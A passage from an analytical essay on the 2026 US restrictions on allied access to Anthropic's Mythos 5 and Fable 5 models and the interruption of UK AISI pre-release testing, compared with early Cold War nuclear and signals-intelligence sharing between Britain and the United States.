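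People in Washington also suggested other motives. Froman reports a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. If that is true, the offence was sharing with an ally's company. Others saw the order as part of a feud that began when Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its models. Donald Trump's remarks a week later fit poorly with the idea that the order was a punishment. He said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

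### The disputed British request

British newspapers soon reported that Keir Starmer, the prime minister, was trying to get Britain exempted. His government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the Telegraph. The Telegraph's source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Administration officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for the whole world than for particular allies.

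The New York Post described the request as a "carve-out" for British citizens and companies (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026). An American official told the Post that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, would be "completely illogical".

Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's Russian-language news item *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). The American officials who described a request were anonymous, and they may have wanted to look firm. Starmer's office had reason to deny a request that Washington had publicly turned down. Britain did not get an exemption, but both accounts could be roughly true if British officials pressed for access without formally asking for one.

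An exemption for British citizens would also have been hard to apply. Anthropic had shut out Americans because it could not tell them from foreigners, and it would have had the same trouble identifying Britons. Exempting named organisations was more workable, since Anthropic would only have to know which customer it was serving. Commerce took that approach two weeks later, but for American organisations.

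British ministers publicly treated the episode as an argument for building more AI at home. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the most advanced AI in the world "was cut off for everyone in Britain". In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister pointed to £1.6 billion of planned investment in British AI and to UK AISI's access to both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

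### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, giving the allies an early chance to argue their case together. Diplomats told Reuters that, around the opening dinner, several delegations had discussed wider access with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed the order. They proposed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. A White House official said only that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to resolving its security concerns.

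Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host of the summit, pushed hardest in public. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Newsday (2026), Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment.

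The G7 summit did not produce an access scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeared to support fair access for other countries but could not grant it over their own government's objections.

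Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" nine days after the summit, in his next letter to Anthropic. The partners he approved in that letter were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Who got access back, and when

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. Its letter of 26 June let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce's letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models.

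| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The general public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved American organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved American organisations, with Anthropic and the government discussing wider access | Users worldwide |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes some sense, because it went to a short list of known organisations, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But Commerce was by then judging users by their employer and approving only American employers, so a British citizen working for an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 before any British power company could.

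In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Baran, Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

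In a plan for working with the American government, Anthropic also promised "designated government partners" earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The plan does not entitle allied governments to early access or to a warning before Commerce acts again.

Foreign access to Mythos 5 took longer to arrange. In early June the European Union had negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. ENISA began testing the model only in early September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The ban accounts for less than three weeks of that delay. For the rest of that time, Anthropic needed no licence to share the model but was still coordinating with the US government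 on which foreign partners could have it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the government could restrict access without issuing an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step.

### Comparisons with nuclear secrecy

The Spectator Australia's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026) predicted that alliances and export controls would increasingly determine who could use the best models, much as they do for nuclear technology. Key compared the episode with Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear missile force, which already depends on American technical support and political backing. She thought the order could be a sign of something worse than that dependence, with Britain shut out of American technologies altogether.

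The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer parallel in some ways. Neither the Act nor the June order made an exception for allies, and the order shut out foreign employees who had helped create the models, much as the Act had shut out Britain's wartime scientists.

The 1946 Act was much harder to undo than the June order, and Britain waited twelve years for weapon designs. A single department issued the June order, apparently without warning allies, and withdrew it in less than three weeks. The department could impose another just as quickly. The order covered the use of two products, so the foreign engineers who had worked on them kept their knowledge of how to build such models.

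British customers could use Fable 5 before the order because Anthropic had decided to sell it to them. A technology deal meant to increase cooperation between the United States and Britain was on hold in June 2026, so Britain had no agreement to invoke. Washington therefore did not break a promise like the one Roosevelt had made to Britain at Hyde Park.

### A precaution or a warning?

According to the administration, it was securing a dangerous technology before releasing it to the world. The official who spoke to the New York Post said the government was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. Later events partly support this account. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, Commerce reassessed the risk, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on the same day. If the government had mainly wanted to keep allies behind, it would have had little reason to restore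 access so soon.

The account is weaker on Mythos 5. Organisations abroad were using Mythos to protect hospitals and power systems before the order, but Commerce let only American organisations resume on 26 June. In its letters, Commerce did not explain why an allied power company was riskier than an American one. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* connects the restrictions with a more transactional approach to alliances, in which allies are trusted partners only in some cases.

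Many people abroad concluded that they could lose access overnight. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," said Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), but he added that it would be wrong not to diversify. That conclusion holds whether Washington meant to fix a flaw or to favour American companies. In either case, a British hospital that relied on one of these models would have lost it on 12 June, and nobody could have told the hospital when it would return.

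Few allies have a good substitute, though. Froman describes a choice between American models that they could lose access to and domestic or open-source models, many of them Chinese, that are slightly less capable and carry their own risks. The German Marshall Fund thinks Europe can't become fully independent and expects it to use its own systems for national security data while keeping American technology for commercial work. European governments also kept cooperating with Washington. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of the minerals and components that AI depends on.

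## British government testing of American AI models and its interruption in 2026

The June order took two models away from Anthropic's customers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until American officials had checked them. It reportedly dropped the request within weeks. The White House could make and drop the request without changing any law because the testing had always been voluntary.

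### What the testers receive and what they give back

UK AISI tests what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Testers can get access to a model well before it is finished. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Few outsiders get such early access. The minister quoted in Hansard said that only "a handful of organisations" had Mythos and Fable before their release.

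Public descriptions of the agreements mention access to models, but not training methods or copies of the weights. The testers therefore seem to rely on hosted access.

In return, the developers get help with security. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its specialists look for vulnerabilities in companies' systems and help strengthen the safeguards. The institute also argues that state-backed evaluators can use national security information in their tests, which a company would find hard to do alone.

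Testing gives the British government early warning of what new AI models can do. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, in April 2026, the institute published the results of its cyber tests within six days. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network on its own, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). Two days later, the security minister cited the testing and warned companies that AI models could increasingly do hacking work that "previously required rare expertise" (Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

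None of this obliges a developer to hand over a model. A House of Commons committee that examined the arrangement in 2026 listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

The institute also signed an agreement with its American counterpart on 2 April 2024. The two would test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute. But neither could promise access that a developer refused to give, and the White House could override the agreement. The American body later became CAISI and, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

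### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners in Project Glasswing on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access to it. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Bloomberg reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that Anthropic did not give the institute a reason for withholding the model.

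OpenAI had acted differently. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials nevertheless worried about a wider protectionist shift among American developers. Some in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

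Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee later that month. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. De Zoete stressed that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and gave Astra as an example, according to Mint.

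That was a fair answer to anyone who thought the institute had lost all its access, but it was less reassuring about Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models. The institute had also used an earlier Mythos model to warn British companies in April, and it could not do the same with Mythos 5.1.

The institute was already under pressure from Parliament. On 7 September Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The letter did not mention Mythos 5.1.

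### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Donald Trump had met Andy Burnham, British prime minister since July, at the United Nations two days before Politico's report.

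A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If American officials see it first, they can repair their own systems before anyone else learns what it can find. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so delaying British testers could leave flaws there unrepaired for longer. Britain was also an unlikely source of attacks, and the official did not explain what risk its testers posed.

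The claim about a consistent policy is harder to assess. UK AISI had tested Astra, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their releases. These tests would fit the policy if the Americans had finished their own checks first each time, because the request concerned only the order of testing. Outsiders could not check whether they had, partly because the administration had refused to publish its AI security framework. Groups on the American left and right were asking it to do so.

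It is also unclear whether the White House request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the withholding as a result of the request. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Public reports do not give the date of the request, so it may have come before or after the launch on 1 September. A link is still likely, because Anthropic's announcement said the company was coordinating foreign access with the government.

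Unlike the Commerce Department's order in June, the White House's message was a request. But Anthropic had little freedom to refuse, because Commerce had kept the right to bring back the June licence requirement.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it relayed the report. The Telegraph's account also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, and it credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

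Narayan confirmed the main point in a speech in London the next day. He said Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access", implying that the institute had never fully lost it. Ministers had not confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan credited a recent AI summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

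Narayan also said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This is the best public evidence that testing had continued or resumed. But it is weak evidence about the dispute, because the September request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Argon is Google's model. The announcement did not list all the models under evaluation, and Narayan did not say that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.

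The reports also do not make clear whether American officials still see each model first. British testers could receive a model before its release but after the Americans. If the American checks took most of that time, the British would have only a few days to find problems, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have little chance to fix them.

When asked whether the access would last, Narayan said anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Neither government published a written commitment alongside his speech, so his confidence was based on private conversations with the administration.

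### A well-funded tester and a small one

The US government wanted to test first, but its civilian testing body, CAISSI, is much smaller than Britain's. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
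|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Leadership in autumn 2026 | A director, Henry de Zoete | No permanent director |
| Published results | Mythos Preview tests within six days of the announcement | Had stopped publishing its research |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Pre-release reviews agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI, among others |

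CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. The US government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could let politics influence the results, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. For Britain, it could mean that the people who check a model work more closely with those who decide whether to share it.

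UK AISI has found ways around the usual limits on government hiring. Farrell writes that it can pay technical experts twice a normal civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending, and that it has a faster approval process for new staff. AI companies still pay much more.

The budget figures understate what the Americans can do, because CAISSI is not their only tester. NSA reviewers also examined Fable 5 before the June order was lifted, and nobody publishes how much the intelligence agencies spend on this work. Still, a rule that made allies wait for CAISSI would make them depend on a small centre with no permanent leader. Meanwhile, a much larger British team, which might find problems the Americans had missed, would sit idle.

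### What Britain did next

MPs had wanted a change of approach even before September. In July, in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to the June restrictions by warning that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, and called for a realistic plan to develop British capabilities.

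On 24 October, after the reversal, the government announced £120 million in extra funding for UK AISI and £130 million for finding and fixing cyber weaknesses in the economy and critical infrastructure. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg report (Reid, 2026), prints these sums in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds. The extra £120 million is worth about $160 million, or sixteen times CAISSI's annual allocation. The report does not give the period over which UK AISI will receive the money.

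The same announcement included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will therefore depend on hosted access to American models, and another order like June's could leave it unable to use the credits. The government will also be accepting large contributions from two companies whose models its institute tests.

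In November the Commons committee that had found ten weaknesses in British safeguards proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with powers to require independent checks of developers' safety claims and to delay or prohibit a model's deployment. Such a law could have forced Anthropic to choose between submitting Mythos 5.1 for testing and keeping it out of Britain, but it could not have overruled the American government. If Washington forbade Anthropic to submit the model, the company would probably withhold it from British customers, and British testers would still be unable to test it.

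Britain also began offering its expertise to other countries. In April, ministers had talked about working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, which had taken an interest in the institute's Mythos tests. On 12 November, Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. They will explore sharing good practice on testing and exchanging what they know about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems.

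The statement creates no legal rights or obligations and does not offer Norway access to any model. Britain can freely teach Norwegian officials the testing methods it has developed itself, but it may need a developer's permission to tell them what it found in an unreleased American model. Its agreements with the developers would determine how much it could say.

The largest plan concerns the G20 group of major economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

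- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also said he was opening up UK AISI's expertise to other countries. His office pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much of that the institute would get. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

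The institute had written to Burnham about the risks, saying that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

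The third aim matters most for British testing. If the G20 agreed to it, UK AISI could cite an international commitment when asking for access, which it has never been able to do. But the United States would have to agree too, since most of the developers are American. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

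## What sustained and what broke sharing across the cases

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that UK AISI's access to American models rests on the companies' goodwill. Few of the older arrangements had such weak backing. But the firmness of a written commitment has not reliably determined whether sharing lasted. Roosevelt's Hyde Park promise failed within two years, while an arrangement between two signals boards has lasted eighty years.

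The table compares the main arrangements and interruptions. The column on alternatives covers what the receiving ally could do if the supply stopped.

| Case | Legal form | Did the legislature know? | What each side supplied | Known leaks | Shared staff and machinery | Recipient's alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec and Hyde Park, 1943–46 | Secret executive agreements | Congress did not | US: plants, money, some data. UK: early research, scientists | Fuchs, Nunn May | Joint committee; British team at Los Alamos | Its own programme, after the war | Truman refused plant designs; Congress then banned sharing |
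| UKUSA, 1946 | Arrangement between agencies | No vote; secret for decades | Both: intercepts and techniques. UK: overseas sites too | Prime, Delisle, Snowden | Liaison staff, shared links, joint bases | National collection, with large gaps | Still running |
| Modus vivendi, 1948 | Unsigned committee minute | Congress's atomic committee did | US: data in nine areas. UK: uranium, and its veto | Fuchs, Maclean | Joint committee, scientific visits | A bomb programme under way | Narrow exchange continued; talks on a wider one failed |
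| Mutual Defense Agreement, 1958 | International agreement under a statute | Yes | US: designs, submarine plant, enriched uranium. UK: designs, plutonium | Fuchs and others, before signing | Joint working groups | Its own bombs and laboratory | Still in force; US support shrank in the 1960s |
| Five Eyes interruptions, 1973–2025 | Government decisions, often secret | Varied | Varied | Not the main cause | Mostly stayed in place | Partial | Narrow cuts, most of them short |
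| Anthropic models, June 2026 | Commercial access, until a Commerce Department letter | Yes, once Anthropic announced the order | US company: hosted access. Allies: payment, some staff | A reported jailbreak, but no allied leak | Foreign staff at Anthropic | Other models, mostly weaker | Fable 5 back worldwide within three weeks; Mythos 5 for American bodies first |
| UK AISI testing, 2026 | Voluntary company agreements | Yes | US companies: pre-release access. UK: security testing | None reported | Agreement on joint tests with US counterpart | No British frontier model | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; Washington reportedly relented in October |

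No single column matches the outcomes. Secret arrangements both failed and survived, and so did arrangements that suffered serious leaks.

### Signals and nuclear sharing in 1946

The year 1946 provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these cases. Truman and Attlee were in office all year, and both knew about the Soviet spy network in Canada. American officials signed the UKUSA intelligence-sharing pact with Britain in March, but in August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear data.

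The two sets of talks had overlapped since the previous autumn. On 15 October 1945 Sir Edward Travis, the head of the British codebreaking agency, met American officers to discuss future collaboration, according to minutes from ANCIB-ANCICC (1945), the joint signals bodies of the U.S. Army and Navy. When the group met again on 1 November, one of Travis's officials and the secretariat had prepared a new draft based on the previous meeting's discussion (ANCIB-ANCICC, 1945). The signals officials were writing terms for work they already did. Two weeks later, by contrast, Truman and Attlee signed their three general sentences on nuclear cooperation and left others to work out the terms.

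Scholars of the British-American relationship often divide into a functional school, which explains cooperation by interests, and an evangelical school, which explains it by shared culture, values and identity. The events of 1946 support the functional school. Language and culture were the same in the nuclear and intelligence negotiations, so they can't explain why only the intelligence negotiations succeeded. Brown notes that on the nuclear side these ties produced "distrust and resentment but no durable arrangements" until 1958. Suspicion and at times outright hostility also limited the early wartime intelligence liaison, according to Seeger (2026) in *The Origin of the US-UK Intelligence "Special Relationship"*.

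Shared culture may still influence which countries get a serious offer. In 1961 France did not get the terms Britain had, though the Americans may have had other reasons. Every full partner in these cases was from the English-speaking world.

American needs explain more of what happened in 1946. In signals intelligence, ending the exchange would have deprived each side of intercepts it could not quickly replace. In nuclear engineering, the Americans thought they had little to learn from Britain, and Truman had already refused to send plant designs before Congress acted. Even in the atomic field, the two countries kept buying uranium together because the Americans needed British help with it.

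The US refusal to share nuclear information lasted so long because the ban was written into law. Congress had to pass a law to move the atomic programme out of army control, and that law included the ban, so a president who changed his mind could not lift it alone. The signals agencies could carry on without legislation.

The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because the two exchanges involved different kinds of information. Many intercepts lose their value quickly and don't help an ally collect the next one, whereas the design of a plutonium plant would have helped Britain become a nuclear power. A government with equally strong interests in both exchanges might still have treated them differently. UKUSA covered codebreaking techniques as well as intercepts, but it gave each side more freedom to withhold techniques, so the kind of information probably affected sharing within signals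 intelligence too.

### How much damage leaks did

News of the Canadian spy ring helped the opponents of sharing nuclear information in 1946, and Fuchs's arrest helped them again in 1950. Yet officials signed the signals intelligence pact in the week of Nunn May's arrest, and the 1958 nuclear agreement came after Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Burgess and Maclean had betrayed Britain.

Geoffrey Prime's case is a better test than Nunn May's of whether signals intelligence sharing could survive the exposure of a spy. Nunn May had leaked atomic secrets, and nobody had yet exposed a comparable spy in the signals exchange. Prime had spied from inside GCHQ, and the Americans kept sharing with the agency after his arrest.

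Fuchs's arrest seems to have ended talks on a larger deal but left the smaller existing one, the modus vivendi, in place. Brown overstates the damage in writing that Fuchs's confession "terminated the tentative modus vivendi". Arneson, the State Department's atomic adviser, described the arrangement as still in force in a paper apparently prepared for the Bermuda conference of December 1953. Information still moved in the nine agreed areas. The Americans gave less than Britain wanted, but Arneson blamed the 1946 Act for this and did not mention Fuchs.

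In both 1946 and 1950, the leak came while officials or legislators were still deciding whether to share, and while powerful people opposed it. Public beliefs about the bomb made the leaks more damaging. According to Brown, publicity around the spy cases strengthened the belief that there was a single secret to making nuclear weapons, although the scientists had been saying otherwise since the war. People who believed this could conclude that one spy had given everything away. Signals work had no such public image because hardly anyone knew the exchange existed.

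British officials thought that leaks mattered. When Pontecorvo disappeared in 1950, the government designed its inquiry to avoid further harm to the nuclear negotiations.

E-International Relations' *The Redemption of British-American Special Intelligence Relationship* argues that Kim Philby and the rest of the Cambridge spy ring "all but destroyed trust" in British reliability in clandestine work. It also quotes the view that the intelligence relationship rests on trust and not on its "architecture". Yet the exchange continued, which is hard to reconcile with these claims unless trust in one agency can survive the loss of trust in another, as it would have if Americans stopped trusting British spies but still trusted British codebreakers.

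Neither restriction in 2026 followed a leak by an ally. In June, the reported problem was a flaw that researchers at an American company had found in an American product. An ally can therefore lose access even if it has protected everything shared with it.

### What Congress knew

Roosevelt's secret promises did not protect Britain once Congress legislated on atomic energy. UKUSA was just as secret and had no statute behind it, but no similar law covered signals intelligence. Secrecy alone therefore does not explain why an agreement failed.

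The administration had consulted Congress's atomic committee on the modus vivendi, which lasted at least nearly six years. The exchange that Congress wrote into law in 1958 has lasted much longer.

The vote itself may not have made the difference. By 1958 the president wanted to share and Britain had something to offer, and the laboratories soon found the exchange useful. An arrangement with that much support might have lasted without a vote if the law had allowed it. A vote also does not ensure that officials will share much, as Britain found between 1963 and 1971.

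In 2026 allied access was more at risk from the executive branch, because Congress left officials to decide case by case instead of writing a strict rule like the one that kept nuclear information from Britain in 1946. After the June order, Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* objected that a few people were making AI policy behind closed doors, and called on Congress to pass a framework. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

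### Mutual need and joint work

Explaining sharing by interests is problematic because one can nearly always find an interest afterwards. The Quebec Agreement is the hard case for this explanation, because Roosevelt signed it after his advisers had concluded that the United States would lose very little by excluding Britain. A friendship between leaders can apparently start an exchange that officials consider unnecessary, but the friendship between Roosevelt and Churchill did not keep this exchange going after Roosevelt died.

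Joint work is a better candidate for what sustains sharing. Engelsberg Ideas' *The secrets of the special relationship* describes the intelligence tie as "a complex web of parallel arrangements" between agencies. *British intelligence and the Anglo-American 'Special Relationship' during the Cold War* (Aldrich, 1998) describes a loose federation of largely separate transatlantic communities, one each for codebreakers, analysts, spies and security officials. Rivalry among the American agencies made this awkward for the British, because friendship with one quite often meant losing the friendship of another.

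The same fragmentation probably protected the exchange, because a quarrel in one community did not have to spread to the rest. Most of the later interruptions affected a single subject or channel. In 1973, much of the daily work seems to have continued while Kissinger was trying to punish Heath.

But the wartime bomb project also had joint staff and a joint committee, and nuclear sharing still stopped. The British team at Los Alamos had come to build a weapon, a job that ended with the war, whereas the codebreakers still had foreign messages to read. Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart, because governments post liaison officers and build joint stations where they already want to cooperate. These arrangements are therefore partly a result of successful sharing.

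### British capability or Sputnik?

Britain's progress on weapons and the launch of Sputnik both help to explain the 1958 agreement, but neither explains it alone. Britain's first bomb test, in 1952, had little effect on US policy. Canada signed its own agreement 19 months after Sputnik but did not get weapon designs. France did not get them either, even after both Sputnik and its own bomb test. Most likely, Sputnik determined when Eisenhower went to Congress, while Britain's weapons work largely determined which ally would benefit and how much it would learn.

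Some kinds of evidence could test this:

- **Early drafts.** If American officials were already drafting an exception for weapon designs before 4 October 1957, Sputnik only hurried along a change that was coming anyway.
- **Congress's reasons.** Private records of the joint committee from early 1958 might show whether doubtful members came round because of Soviet missiles or British tests.
- **American views of the British tests.** If Strauss and his colleagues had concluded from the earlier tests that Britain was nearly there, it would matter much less that its first full hydrogen bomb success came after Eisenhower's promise.

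One small piece of evidence counts against the idea that British capability triggered the agreement. British research impressed the American experts at the first meetings in August 1958, but they may have been less sure of its quality before the two governments signed the agreement.

American support fell during the cutback of 1963 to 1971, when Britain was testing less, but the shock of Sputnik had faded by then too, so the cutback alone can't confirm the capability explanation. British officials in 1987 stressed technical credibility, while the NonPro Archive today stresses politics. Both could be right about their own periods, since an exchange that began for technical reasons may later continue because neither government wants the dispute that ending it would cause.

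### 2026 compared with 1943 and 1946

Britain contributed work in both periods and was then shut out. British scientists helped build the bomb, and UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before Anthropic withheld its successor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release evaluations.

Britain contributed much more to the bomb project than UK AISI contributes to building frontier models. British research helped start the project, and the mission at Los Alamos helped design the weapon, whereas UK AISI finds weaknesses in models that American companies would have built without it. The exclusions in each case also left Britain with different knowledge. Its scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing enough to help build a British bomb, while a tester who spends weeks attacking a model through hosted access learns how it behaves but not how to train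 one.

The rule of January 1943 resembles the 2026 restrictions in one respect. Conant treated Britain's lack of plants as a reason to withhold knowledge about them, and Axios reports that the Trump administration criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry while keeping the most powerful models from allies. But Conant's test was whether an ally could use the information in a shared fight. Allied hospitals and power companies were already using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, which gave them a good claim to Mythos 5 under that test. The order was therefore stricter than Conant's rule on this point.

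The American explanation in September, also simpler than any Conant wrote, was that the developers were American, so Americans should check their models first. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports this alongside Trump's remark that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, and says, citing Politico, that the companies did not object to the request. They had reason not to, since, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the threat of immediate export controls backed the government's voluntary reviews.

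Conant believed that the United States would lose little by ending the exchange. Chatham House argues that the United States does lose today by shutting out allied safety institutes, because this weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in an AI crisis. Press accounts credit British lobbying for Washington's quick reversal in October. American officials may have come to agree with Chatham House, but none has publicly said that the administration felt the loss of the British test results.

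Washington could lift the 2026 restrictions within weeks because, unlike the 1946 ban, they were not written into a statute. But Britain still had no binding commitment from Washington, and formal recognition as an ally might not provide one. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* warns that Washington could grant or remove privileged access for "trusted partners" at will.

Cooperation on materials continued in 2026, as it had with uranium in 1946. On 15 November, Britain, Australia and seven other countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They agreed to set up working groups, while British testers still had only private assurances about access to models. The comparison is inexact because Washington had dropped its September request by then. Still,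 in both years the Americans made firmer arrangements for supplies they needed than for knowledge or access that Britain wanted.

### Few cases and secret records

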